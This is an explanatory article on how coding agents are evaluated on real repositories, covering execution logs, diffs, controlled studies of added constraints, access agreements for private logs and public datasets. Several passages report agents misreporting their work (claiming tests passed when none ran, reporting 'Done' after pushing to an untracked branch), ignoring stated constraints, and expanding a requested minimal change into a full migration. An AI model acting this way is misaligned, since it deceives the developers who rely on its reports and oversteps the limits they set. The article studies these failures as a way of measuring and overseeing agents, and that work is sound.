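# Evaluating Coding Agents on Real Repositories: Execution Logs, Benchmarks and Controlled Studies of Added Constraints

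## What a coding agent leaves behind and what a constraint study compares

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. A developer describes a bug or a feature, and the agent works on a copy of the project's code (its repository) and returns a proposed change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues, based on more than 120,000 repositories, that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

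Organisations that let agents work on their code often want to limit what the agents can do. A team may forbid edits outside one directory, cut off network access, or require a new test with every fix. Any such limit is a constraint, and it may prevent the agent from finishing some tasks it would otherwise have finished. Measuring this effect requires running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the constraint and comparing the results.

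Until 2026, companies and individual developers kept private nearly all the step-by-step records of agents working on real projects, so outsiders had little to study. Large public sets now exist. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, which covers 635,886 agent sessions in 40,565 public repositories. Experiments that assign a constraint at random are still scarce, as are records from private codebases.

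### The records of one bug fix

In an invented but ordinary case, a user reports that a library's CSV export drops the last row when a table has exactly 1,000 rows. The maintainer, who has the authority to accept or reject changes to the repository, assigns the report to an agent. The agent searches for the export function, reads four files, runs the existing tests, writes a short script that reproduces the fault, changes one comparison, adds a test, runs everything again and proposes the change. The maintainer asks for a clearer test name and then merges the change. Three weeks later, another developer has to edit the same function because empty tables now crash the export.

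The earliest record is the prompt, the text that starts the agent, which here is the user's bug report. Richards and colleagues found that 18.0% of sessions on GitHub's cloud platform start from an assigned issue like this one, 29.5% from a comment that mentions the agent on an existing proposal, and 15.9% from a prompt typed into an interface such as the website. The session record often omits part of the prompt, such as the repository's standing instruction file or the comment thread around the request. If the missing instruction file contains a line such as "never edit generated files", a study of constraints may treat an agent as unconstrained when it already had a constraint.

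The execution log records, step by step, the prompts, the tool calls (file operations and commands the model requests), their results, and the number of tokens, the small units of text in which vendors meter a model's use. Only the log shows which four files the agent read, which script reproduced the fault, and that the tests ran before the edit as well as after it. Logs are long even for small jobs. Sessions in AgentLogs average 45.6 tool calls, of which about 40% are file operations and 37% are shell commands. Logs are better evidence of what an agent did than of why. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 recorded sessions and found separate reasoning text in only 11.5% of them, with a median length of 40 characters.

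The diff is the exact set of lines added and removed, here one comparison and a new test. An agent that investigated carefully would leave the same diff as one that guessed right. The diff is still enough to check some constraints. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding tasks with added engineering requirements, uses it to check which paths an agent changed and how many files and lines. The benchmark needs the log to check whether a command ran, with which options and in what order. So the maintainer in the example could verify "edit only the export module" from the diff alone, but would need the log to verify "reproduce the fault before changing anything".

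The agent submits the diff in a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it enters the main code. According to GitHub's documentation, a pull request also includes the description, the discussion, the sequence of commits (saved steps) and the results of automated checks. It does not record how the agent arrived at the change, but its commits can link to a log that does. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), every commit from GitHub's cloud agent now carries a permanent link to the full log.

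Along with the change, the agent leaves its own account of its work, in a final message or in the pull request description. Busy developers read this account first, but it is weak evidence. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, it mentioned about one action in eleven, largely because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. False claims are more worrying. One report included the sentence "All tests pass." although the log contained only file reads and text searches. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. In many of these cases the agent had also done real work. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a branch that the pull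 request did not track. Both papers draw on the same collection of sessions, from developers who chose to install a recording tool, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings. But in any setting, a grader needs to check the result itself as well as the agent's account of it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent's final message may announce a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

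Code review leaves a record of comments, requested changes and approvals. A request for a clearer test name, for example, is evidence of what a maintainer cares about. A lack of comments is harder to interpret. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a count by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review, so a merge does not prove that anybody examined the change closely.

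Another record is the later history of the code, which in the example contains the only sign that the fix had broken something. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days. A later fix touched one of the same files in 22.9% of cases, but closer checking found a fix aimed at the agent's own change in only 4.5%. In the same repositories, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). These merges date from late 2024 to mid-2025, which is a long time ago for coding agents. Results of this kind also depend heavily on the method of analysis. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, asked whether people modify code from the autonomous agent Devin sooner than human code. Across repositories, 15 of their 22 analyses showed that people did when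 every line was treated as independent, but only 3 did after allowing for lines in the same repository changing together.

### What stays fixed and what changes

A model acts on a repository through a harness, the software around it that provides tools, prompts and limits. Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses, which some papers call scaffolds. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The success rate is the share of runs that a grader counts as solving the task. The grader usually relies on hidden tests, which the agent does not see and which run after it finishes.

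In a study, a constraint is a limit on how the agent may do a task that could also be given without that limit. A stated constraint is one the agent reads and could ignore. The environment imposes an enforced constraint regardless of what the agent decides. Each condition being compared is called an arm, so the simplest study has two arms, one with the constraint and one without.

Such a study evaluates a model together with its harness. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model and 169 tasks fixed, gave the model little room for context, and changed how the harness shortened old tool results and reacted to stalled work. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. Gaps that large are not typical. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and found that no harness was consistently best. The choice of harness still mattered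 for some models. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 percentage points with one model, but led one of them by 14 points with another model on a small set of hard tasks.

The effect of a constraint can also depend on the pairing of model and harness. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under security restrictions enforced by the operating system. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna in the Codex harness, the strictest policy lowered the success rate from 71.9% to 53.9%, a loss of 18.0 points. With the same model in the Grok Build harness, the rate fell from 34.5% to 25.5%, a loss of 9.0 points. Both losses are about a quarter of the starting rate. With the model Grok 4.5, however, the losses differed both in points (13.9 in Codex and 7.1 in Grok Build) and as a share of the starting rate. If the harness changes between arms, or updates itself partway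 through the study, researchers can no longer tell what caused a difference.

### With minus without

The central quantity is a subtraction:

difference = success rate with the constraint − success rate without it

Both rates come from the same agent on the same tasks. A result of −5 points means the agent solved five fewer tasks per hundred under the constraint. When every task appears in both arms, the design is paired, and an unusually hard task lowers both rates instead of only the rate of the arm it was assigned to.

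Suppose that an agent attempts ten tasks, once in each arm, and that the constraint is "edit only files in the export directory".

| Task | Without the constraint | With the constraint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | solved | none |
| 2 | solved | solved | none |
| 3 | solved | solved | none |
| 4 | solved | solved | none |
| 5 | solved | failed | lost |
| 6 | solved | failed | lost |
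| 7 | failed | solved | gained |
| 8 | failed | solved | gained |
| 9 | failed | failed | none |
| 10 | failed | failed | none |
| Solved | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 lost, 2 gained |

The success rate is 60% in both arms, but four tasks had different outcomes. Perhaps tasks 5 and 6 failed under the constraint because they needed an edit to a shared helper outside the permitted directory, while tasks 7 and 8 failed without it because the agent rewrote too much and broke another feature. A team whose work mostly resembles tasks 5 and 6 would solve far fewer tasks under the constraint, even though the overall rate is unchanged. The difference between the two rates is always tasks gained minus tasks lost, divided by the number of tasks, so readers can't tell from the rates alone how many tasks were gained and how many were lost.

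Chance could also explain the changes. Models behave differently from run to run, and Liu and Han measured this variation by rerunning the same agent on the same tasks with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes flipped between pass and fail. The flips went in both directions, so most of them cancelled out in the total. At that rate, about one task in ten would change without a constraint. Four changes are more than a rerun would usually produce, but with one run per arm, nobody can tell which of the four the constraint caused.

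*From Evidence to Action* (2026) shows the same pattern in real data. It compares two harnesses for one family of models, and their results differed on 134 of 570 cases even though a case counted as solved only if at least two of three runs succeeded. One harness alone solved 75 of those cases and the other alone solved 59. The net gap is therefore 16 cases, or under 3 percentage points, while the results differed on nearly a quarter of the set.

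### What the number is for

The benefits of limiting a coding agent are usually easier to argue for than the drawbacks. GitHub says it runs its cloud agent behind a firewall by default because open internet access could let code or secrets leak out. An administrator deciding whether to loosen or tighten such a rule needs to know how it affects the agent's work. If the agent completes one fewer task in a hundred, most security teams would accept the rule without much discussion. If it completes fifteen fewer, they might look for a narrower rule or exempt certain repositories.

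Davidovich and colleagues found larger losses when they tested twelve agents on 89 tasks. The strictest policy lowered success by between 7.1 and 18.3 points, depending on the agent. Agents that lost less success did not always have smaller cost increases. Grok 4.5 had the smallest loss of success, but its cost per task rose by 167.3%, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18.0 points and its cost rose by only 16.0%. With three runs per task and no error intervals, they present these figures as a spread and not as a ranking. The agents were not responsible for all of the loss, since seven of the 89 tasks required something that the policy forbade. An administrator would want those seven reported separately, because a better agent could not complete them under the same policy.

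A near-zero difference in success may not show that a stated constraint is harmless, because the agent may have ignored it. A study therefore also has to report the compliance rate, the share of stated constraints that a run actually obeyed. Zhu and colleagues gave 14 pairings of model and harness the same 358 tasks with and without a list of engineering requirements. Completion changed by +0.7 points on average, and by between −4.1 and +4.5 points for single pairings. These results don't show that agents can meet all the requirements with so little effect on completion, because even the most compliant system tested, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, met only 70.1% of the individual requirements and passed every item on the list in just 19.0% of tasks. The second figure is harsh, because one missing line in a final report fails the whole task, and so does a low-priority requirement that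 the agent rightly gave up for a more important one. Even so, Zhu and colleagues warn that "an agent can solve the task while ignoring a constraint", and in that case the difference in success doesn't measure the effect of obeying it.

Enforcing a constraint removes most of this doubt, but the constraint may still have had nothing to prevent. If the agent would never have used the network on these tasks, blocking the network changes nothing, and the zero reflects only the tasks. Logs from the runs without the constraint, if they were kept, can settle this by showing how often the agent did what the constraint forbids.

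### The order of decisions

A study starts with a constraint that someone is actually considering and the largest loss they would accept for it. That loss is the non-inferiority margin, and the team must set it before seeing any results, because the temptation to fit it to them is too great. The team then works out which records the study needs. Diffs are enough for a rule about which files the agent may edit, but a rule about the order of work requires logs, so a team that cannot get logs should study a different rule.

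Next, the team must choose tasks where the constraint could make a difference and where a solution still exists under it. It can then decide whether to state the constraint or enforce it, and freeze the model, the harness and everything else that both arms share. It should also write down how it will grade success and compliance before the first run. The team can then set the number of tasks and runs, which depends on the margin and on how often outcomes change between identical runs. Finally, it decides whether to repeat the comparison in live development. Developers there rarely want the same job done twice, so the team usually has to assign each new task to one arm at random instead of running it in both.

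## Why most execution logs stay private and how outsiders get access

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, write an execution log for every session by default, as Zhu, Jacob and colleagues explain in *TraceLab* (2026). The developer can read everything in these logs except the model's reasoning, which both vendors encrypt. A company whose developers use these agents therefore already has most of the records it would need for a study, but people outside the company can seldom see any of them.

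### Why companies and developers hold logs back

A log includes the text an agent reads from each file it opens, so fixing one bug can copy long stretches of thirty files into it. Publishing the log of work on a private project therefore reveals parts of the project, along with whatever the developer wrote about its faults. Removing the code by hand is rarely practical because logs can be very long. In the 183-session preview of ACT-2.5B, a planned public dataset of developers' agent sessions, the messages in the longest session total about 2.65 million characters, the length of about five novels.

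Logs also contain information that nobody meant to record. A failed command can print an access key, and a project's history contains colleagues' names and email addresses. The ACT-2.5B team removes credentials and contact details and disguises home directory names. It still withheld 17 of the 200 sessions drawn for the preview, two after a scan for identifiers and 15 after looking at embedded images, where a text filter would miss a password.

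Logs of agents that run locally are scattered across developers' machines, so a researcher has to ask each developer for them. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues gathered theirs from 43 developers and describe the collection as their own day-to-day use. GitHub's cloud platform, by contrast, displays the logs of sessions on public repositories, which is why AgentLogs could grow so large without anyone having to opt in. Richards and colleagues collected no local sessions and nothing from private repositories.

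Even a willing developer may not have the right to share a log, because the code may belong to an employer or a client and the vendor's data terms may add further limits. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot that took Claude Code conversations only from consumer users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, even though outside researchers would see only grouped results, so it missed the work that employers would most like to know about.

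Permission to use logs for one purpose does not cover every other purpose. Contributors to ACT-2.5B sign an authorisation that explicitly mentions public release, which goes well beyond letting a vendor train on a conversation. A team planning its own study should read the terms for its exact account type, check whether they allow it to keep, share and publish logs, and save a dated copy of the terms.

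Logs are also worth money because they show step by step how an agent handled real problems, which makes them useful for training the next agent. ACT-2.5B excludes sessions that touched any repository in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, and this precaution mainly makes sense if other people will train models on the data. Logs also record an agent's failures, which a vendor has an obvious reason to keep from competitors and customers, though that motive is harder to document than the others. In its pilot, Anthropic classed unflattering findings about its product as research results, so they were not a reason to withhold data.

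### Totals from inside a company

A vendor's own researchers can study its private logs and publish only totals. Richards and colleagues describe one such study, *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026), in which Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million GitHub Copilot conversations containing 95.1 million turns. The number of conversations is roughly 37 times the number of tasks in AgentLogs, where a task is the nearest equivalent to a conversation. The Microsoft team released no logs and reported no prompts, tool inputs or agent output.

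Totals on this scale are useful for checking whether a study resembles ordinary use. If every task in a benchmark ends after one request but real conversations go on for several, the benchmark leaves out the part where a user corrects the agent or adds a new rule. But outsiders can't break the totals down in ways the original researchers didn't choose, so nobody outside Microsoft can use them to find out how often an agent did something the user had forbidden.

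Readers also have to trust the sampling, the exclusions and the code that did the counting. A sample of 13.5 million conversations makes random error tiny, but it doesn't help much with mistakes in any of these. For example, a mistaken definition of a failed tool call would bias the results as much as it would in a sample of a thousand.

### Questions that the vendor runs for outsiders

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote a set of questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. Software then sorted the answers into clusters and dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts but never saw the conversations.

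Researchers studying constraints could use this method to estimate how often developers tell an agent to leave certain files alone, and how often the agent seems to obey. A benchmark can't show how often developers give that instruction, because its designers choose which constraints appear.

The weak point is that Claude supplies the answers and nobody can check them against the conversations. Anthropic warns that if a question's wording implies there was a problem, Claude will find one in every conversation. If asked "Which instruction did the agent break?", Claude would therefore report violations even in sessions that contained no instructions to break, unless the question offered "none" as an answer. Anthropic discarded one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

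The groups had first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read directly. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on it failed on the real data. A study of coding agents could now test its questions on public agent logs, which are much closer to the private logs it would analyze.

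METR also checked Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI. It compared estimates of this kind with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This is encouraging, although estimates can correlate well with the true times and still all be too high. A constraint study could check Claude's judgments of compliance in a similar way, by having people label a set of readable logs and measuring how often Claude agrees with them.

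The pilot could not produce a controlled comparison. Anthropic chose a period spanning a model release so that METR could compare use before and after it. Researchers could study a vendor's tightening of a default permission the same way, but users may bring different work in the second period, and some may avoid jobs that the new rule makes awkward. Each study also drew its own random sample, so researchers could not follow the same developers from one study to the next.

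Anthropic ran every query and reviewed every cluster before sharing it. It removed or edited 1.8% of METR's clusters, which covered 2.96% of the conversations, and gave a brief reason each time. It also published the results the groups received. Outsiders can therefore see that the review removed little, but they can't see how many conversations Claude put in the wrong cluster.

Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because its description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic thinks a private tool is very unlikely to show up this way, since many unrelated users would have to be using it. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. This will protect people better but also hide rare behaviour,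 such as an agent breaking an unusual rule.

### Logs with the text removed

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues released a row of data for each of 357,161 model calls in 4,265 sessions. They replaced names with stable pseudonyms and deleted user messages and tool inputs and outputs, but kept the length of each text, the token counts and the times.

The remaining data is useful for planning a study's budget. At list prices, the median session cost $0.61, the average was $9.70, and one session in a hundred cost $178 or more. A team that multiplies the median cost by its number of runs will badly underestimate the bill. Only 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but they took up 85% of total tool time. If a constraint makes a few slow commands slower, more runs could hit the time limit in the constrained arm than in the other, even if the limit looked generous.

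The released data omits shell commands and file edits, so it can't show whether an agent obeyed a rule. In Claude Code, the shell tool, the file reader and the file editor account for most calls. A shell call might run the tests, delete a directory or download a package, and these look much the same without the command. Without the edits, nobody can reconstruct the diff and grade the work.

Readers need to take less on trust here than with published totals, because the researchers released their collection and analysis code and most of the figures come from fields that the agents' software wrote automatically. The main uncertainty is whether the findings apply to other developers. These 43 developers used agents mostly to build and evaluate research systems, and a bank's developers may work very differently.

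### Full logs from people who agree to publish them

ACT-2.5B is meant to keep the text of its 26,999 sessions. Each session includes the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start), the tool definitions, the user's messages, and the tool calls with their results. Outsiders now have only the preview, but the makers plan to release the full set once a journal or conference accepts their paper and they have finished checking the redactions.

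With the full text, a researcher can find a stated constraint and follow what the agent did about it. If a user writes "don't touch the database schema" and the agent edits the schema forty steps later, the log would include the instruction, the edit and anything the user said in between. As in other collections, the agent's reasons would often be missing, since 34% of the sessions contain no reasoning text.

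Redaction and consent both change which sessions are available. Most of the sessions withheld from the preview had failed the image check, so work involving screenshots, such as fixing the layout of a web page, is probably underrepresented. If screening removed 8.5% of the whole collection, as it did in the preview, about 2,300 sessions would be lost. Leaving out the SWE-bench Verified repositories avoids contaminating the benchmark but also removes projects that have ready-made tests. People who agree to publish their sessions may also avoid recording their most sensitive work, the work on which employers are most likely to impose constraints.

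Outsiders can check much of this because the preview includes the text of the consent form and a record of what the makers excluded. They have to trust that redaction did not alter the commands and file names relevant to their question. They also have no comparison arm, so a session in which the agent ignored a rule and finished the job cannot show whether it would have finished while obeying the rule.

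### Working inside the company

Outsiders get the deepest access when a company lets them examine it from the inside. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. Any outsider who wants private records from an AI company would have to negotiate similar terms, even for a subject as different as constraints on coding agents.

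*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, contains METR's summary of what it saw. The summary includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys, spending on AI agents, counts of pull requests and lines of code, and about 15 interviews. It doesn't mention execution logs of individual coding sessions, and Anthropic redacted the more detailed version, so readers can't tell whether METR saw any.

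In return, Anthropic could redact anything in the report that was not already public. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, which they did. METR submitted about 100 pages, and The Indian Express quotes it as saying that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic had also refused a few requests for data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

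The public version still includes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It also includes some supporting evidence, showing that growth on a benchmark index rose 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It gives readers much less evidence about causes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that the use of AI accounts for around 80% of the speed-up. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted material makes a stronger case. That may be right, but Infobae also reports that researchers at both organisations had doubts about how to interpret the evidence, so the full version might persuade some readers less than he expects.

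Trusting METR gives the public information it could not get from published documents. METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. For a constraint study, an outsider could similarly check whether a vendor's published success rates match its internal ones, even if the tasks stay secret.

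Redaction does less damage when the conclusions don't depend on what the company removes. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to a METR thread reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the top that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement takes the company almost no effort and tells readers how much they can conclude from the published evidence.

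### What an access agreement has to fix

An outside team has the most bargaining power before the first run, so it should settle the terms then. The terms should at least list what the host will keep for every run, including runs that crash.

| Record for each run | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|
| Task and exact starting version of the code | Both arms began with the same work |
| Assigned arm and start time | Nobody moved runs between arms or ran one arm much later |
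| Model, harness version, permission settings and instruction files | Only the constraint differed |
| Full prompt | A stated constraint actually reached the agent |
| Tool calls with arguments and results | The agent obeyed the rule, or tried to break it |
| Final diff and test results | Another grader would reach the same verdict |
| Time, tokens and reason the run ended | Neither arm lost more runs to crashes or limits |

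Some hosts will not let the tool calls leave their premises. Outsiders can instead write a script that reads each full log on the host's computers and returns a few simple facts, such as whether the agent edited a file outside the permitted directory. They should test the script on public logs first, then check its output against a random sample of the private logs, which they read on site. Anthropic's pilot had no such step, so nobody could trace a misleading cluster back to the conversations in it.

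The host will usually insist, with good reason, on doing the redaction, but the agreement can still require that outsiders see the material before redaction. METR had this access in an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR worked from a version with five passages that the public one lacks, and that it tried to mark where its conclusions drew on private evidence. In an experiment, whoever redacts the logs should not know which arm a run belongs to or whether it succeeded. The host should also report how much it removed from each arm. For example, if logs of blocked network requests contain more internal addresses, redaction will remove more from the constrained arm and distort any comparison that uses the remaining logs.

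Hosts need protection as well. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR's *Updates* page also reports two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An agreement should therefore state who may open the logs, where the logs stay, and on what date the outsiders will delete their copies.

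The publication terms in Anthropic's pilot are a reasonable starting point. The company could review the work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the researchers were free to publish, even if the findings were inconvenient for Anthropic. Two of these grounds need tighter wording in a constraint study. A host that disputes a draft's accuracy should be able to attach a reply but not block publication, and its review should have a deadline. "Confidential information" needs a definition, because a host could otherwise apply it to the success rates.

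The right to publish matters most for a null result, which here means a comparison that detects no loss from the constraint. A company that sells a security restriction would gladly publish one, but a company that advertises how much its agent achieves without restrictions might prefer to keep it quiet. Researchers also tend not to write up dull results, so a right to publish is not enough. The agreement should list the figures that will be published regardless of the outcome: the number of tasks and runs in each arm, every exclusion, both success rates, the difference with its margin of error, and the compliance rate. If the host ends the study early, the researchers should be free to disclose that the study existed and that the host stopped it.

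## Public records of agent work and what they can show

Researchers without an access agreement can still work from four large collections of records that developers have left in public. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses files found on GitHub from SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's chats with a coding assistant as text inside the project. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains execution logs from developers who had installed a recording tool called Entire. The fourth collection, AgentLogs, comes from GitHub's cloud platform.

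| | AIDev | SpecStory files | SWE-chat | AgentLogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection method | Search for marks that agents leave on pull requests | Search for chat files that developers committed to public repositories | Search for logs from developers who opted in to recording | Download from GitHub's public Agents tab, with no opt-in |
| Size | 932,791 pull requests, 116,211 repositories | 11,579 sessions, 1,300 repositories | Almost 18,000 sessions, 707 repositories | 635,886 sessions, 40,565 repositories |
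| Recorded | Title, description, dates and outcome; diffs and reviews for 33,596 pull requests | Developers' messages, agents' replies, some tool calls | Full logs, diffs, and whether a person or the agent wrote each committed line | Prompts, tool calls and results, token use, linked pull requests, failed sessions |
| Missing | Execution logs | The model, often the agent, and the final outcome | Abandoned work, merge decisions | Commits, many instruction files, the model for 25.3% of sessions, all local work |
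| Over-represented | OpenAI Codex | New projects with one developer | Claude Code users and Entire's own repository | GitHub's Copilot agent |

The datasets define a session differently. In the SpecStory files and SWE-chat, a session is a whole conversation, which may contain dozens of requests, while AgentLogs counts each execution of the agent separately. It is fairer to compare those conversations with the 363,624 tasks in AgentLogs, which has about 20 times as many tasks as SWE-chat has sessions.

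### Who ends up in each collection

AIDev contains only work that carries a visible sign of an agent. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), these signs include dedicated bot accounts, labels that an agent's platform adds, and details in the commit data. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that OpenAI Codex accounted for 411,621 of the 456,535 pull requests in AIDev's first release, although Codex had launched only that May. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched commits made up to autumn 2025 and found 850,157 from Claude Code and only 843 from Codex. Popularity can't explain both results. Agents mark their work differently, so a comparison that uses only one of these sources partly measures those differences.

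The diffs and reviews in AIDev cover only 2,807 repositories, all with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that projects that routinely merge agents' work have already adapted their processes to agents, so teams just starting out are probably rare in this data. AIDev's newer release has 2.7 million pull requests but still no logs. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, collected logs for 7,581 Copilot pull requests by opening each public session page in an automated browser and saving what it displayed.

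The SpecStory files come mostly from small, young projects. Of the repositories that Tang, Xu and colleagues found, 67.3% had a single contributor and 90.8% dated from 2025 or later. The median repository had 15 commits over four active days. Teams where one person writes the rules and another gives the agent its tasks must therefore be uncommon. The researchers removed 3,512 duplicates, more than half of them from one developer who kept backup copies of the same chats. They also left out 1,705 sessions with command-line agents such as Claude Code, so their figures describe chats inside code editors.

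SWE-chat relies on commits to collect session logs, so it misses sessions that developers abandon without committing anything. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could affect the average success rating. A language model rated the collected sessions 73.2 out of 100 on average. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of the true total and were all rated zero, the average would be 58.6.

About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from Entire's own repository, and filtering can raise that share. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used only English-language Claude Code sessions from the first release in which the agent wrote all the code and showed no known misbehaviour. A random sample of 100 of these would have included about 31 from Entire's repository. The paper instead took sessions from each repository in turn, up to four from each, and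 reached 100 sessions from 41 repositories.

SWE-chat also keeps growing under the same name. Between the April and September 2026 releases, it went from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. The share of agents' code that survived into commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%, which may be because agents improved or because developers in the added repositories work differently. Two studies of SWE-chat can disagree because they used different releases.

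### AgentLogs and its limits

Richards and colleagues searched nearly two million public repositories with at least 10 stars, querying GitHub's API for tasks that developers had given to cloud agents. Only 2.18% of the repositories had any. For each task, they downloaded every session with its log, pull request and pull request history. The documented API leaves out details such as what triggered a session, so they took those from an undocumented one.

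The collection includes sessions that ended in an error and sessions whose pull request nobody merged, because developers did not have to opt in or commit anything. This is a large advantage over SWE-chat for studying constraints, since a constraint that makes agents fail will produce sessions that developers abandon.

However, nearly all the data comes from one harness, Copilot. It accounts for 98.8% of workflow runs, the automated jobs in which agents work, although GitHub's platform can also run agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models vary more, with Claude models in 56.4% of sessions and GPT models in 17.5%. Researchers who want to compare models have to drop the 25.3% of sessions with no recorded model, and they can't assume those sessions resemble the rest.

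Studying a written rule takes extra work. AgentLogs doesn't include commits, so a researcher has to get the diff from the repository or from the edits in the log. When the instruction file is also missing, the researcher has to search the project's history for the version in force when the agent ran.

Changes to GitHub can also look like changes in how agents behave. Between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were requests for code review, which are rare at other times. Richards and colleagues think GitHub briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions. If a team had added a rule on 1 December, its agents might have seemed to edit much less code that week, regardless of the rule's actual effect.

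### What researchers have found in the records

In 41.1% of SWE-chat's sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that developers committed. People and agents both contributed in 33.9%, and people wrote all the committed code in 25.0%, using the agent for tasks such as explaining code or handling version control. A success rate based on the agent's diff would not measure how well the agent did in a session where the developer only wanted an explanation. Of all the code that agents produced, 59.4% was committed, although this figure covers only the 47.7% of sessions where Baumann and colleagues could clearly match committed lines to a session.

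Logs like these can also show whether agents do what a planned constraint would prevent. Of the 2 million tool calls in SWE-chat, 1.6% were shell commands that mainly use the network, such as curl and ssh, and 0.3% were web searches or page fetches. A network block could affect more calls than these, because package installs and pushes to GitHub also need the network but fall under other categories in the count. The average session also has over 100 tool calls, so even a rare kind of call could turn up in many sessions.

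In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a newer and broader set of SpecStory files with SWE-chat's first release, for a total of 20,574 sessions. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained. A second pass rejected nearly half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. The most common of seven kinds of failure was breaking an explicit instruction (38.33% of episodes), ahead of misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) and misreporting the agent's own work (22.58%). For example, one developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse.

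The 38.33% is a share of complaints. It doesn't measure how often agents break instructions, because nobody counted the instructions they obeyed. It probably also overstates broken instructions as a share of all failures, since developers tend to object when an agent breaks a rule but may quietly fix a small bug themselves.

From February 2025 to April 2026, failures per developer message fell, while broken instructions made up a growing share of those failures. Both can happen while agents get better at following instructions. Suppose developers make 100 complaints per thousand messages, 30 of them about broken instructions, and a year later they make 50, with 20 about broken instructions. The share of complaints about broken instructions has risen from 30% to 40%, but their rate per thousand messages has fallen by a third.

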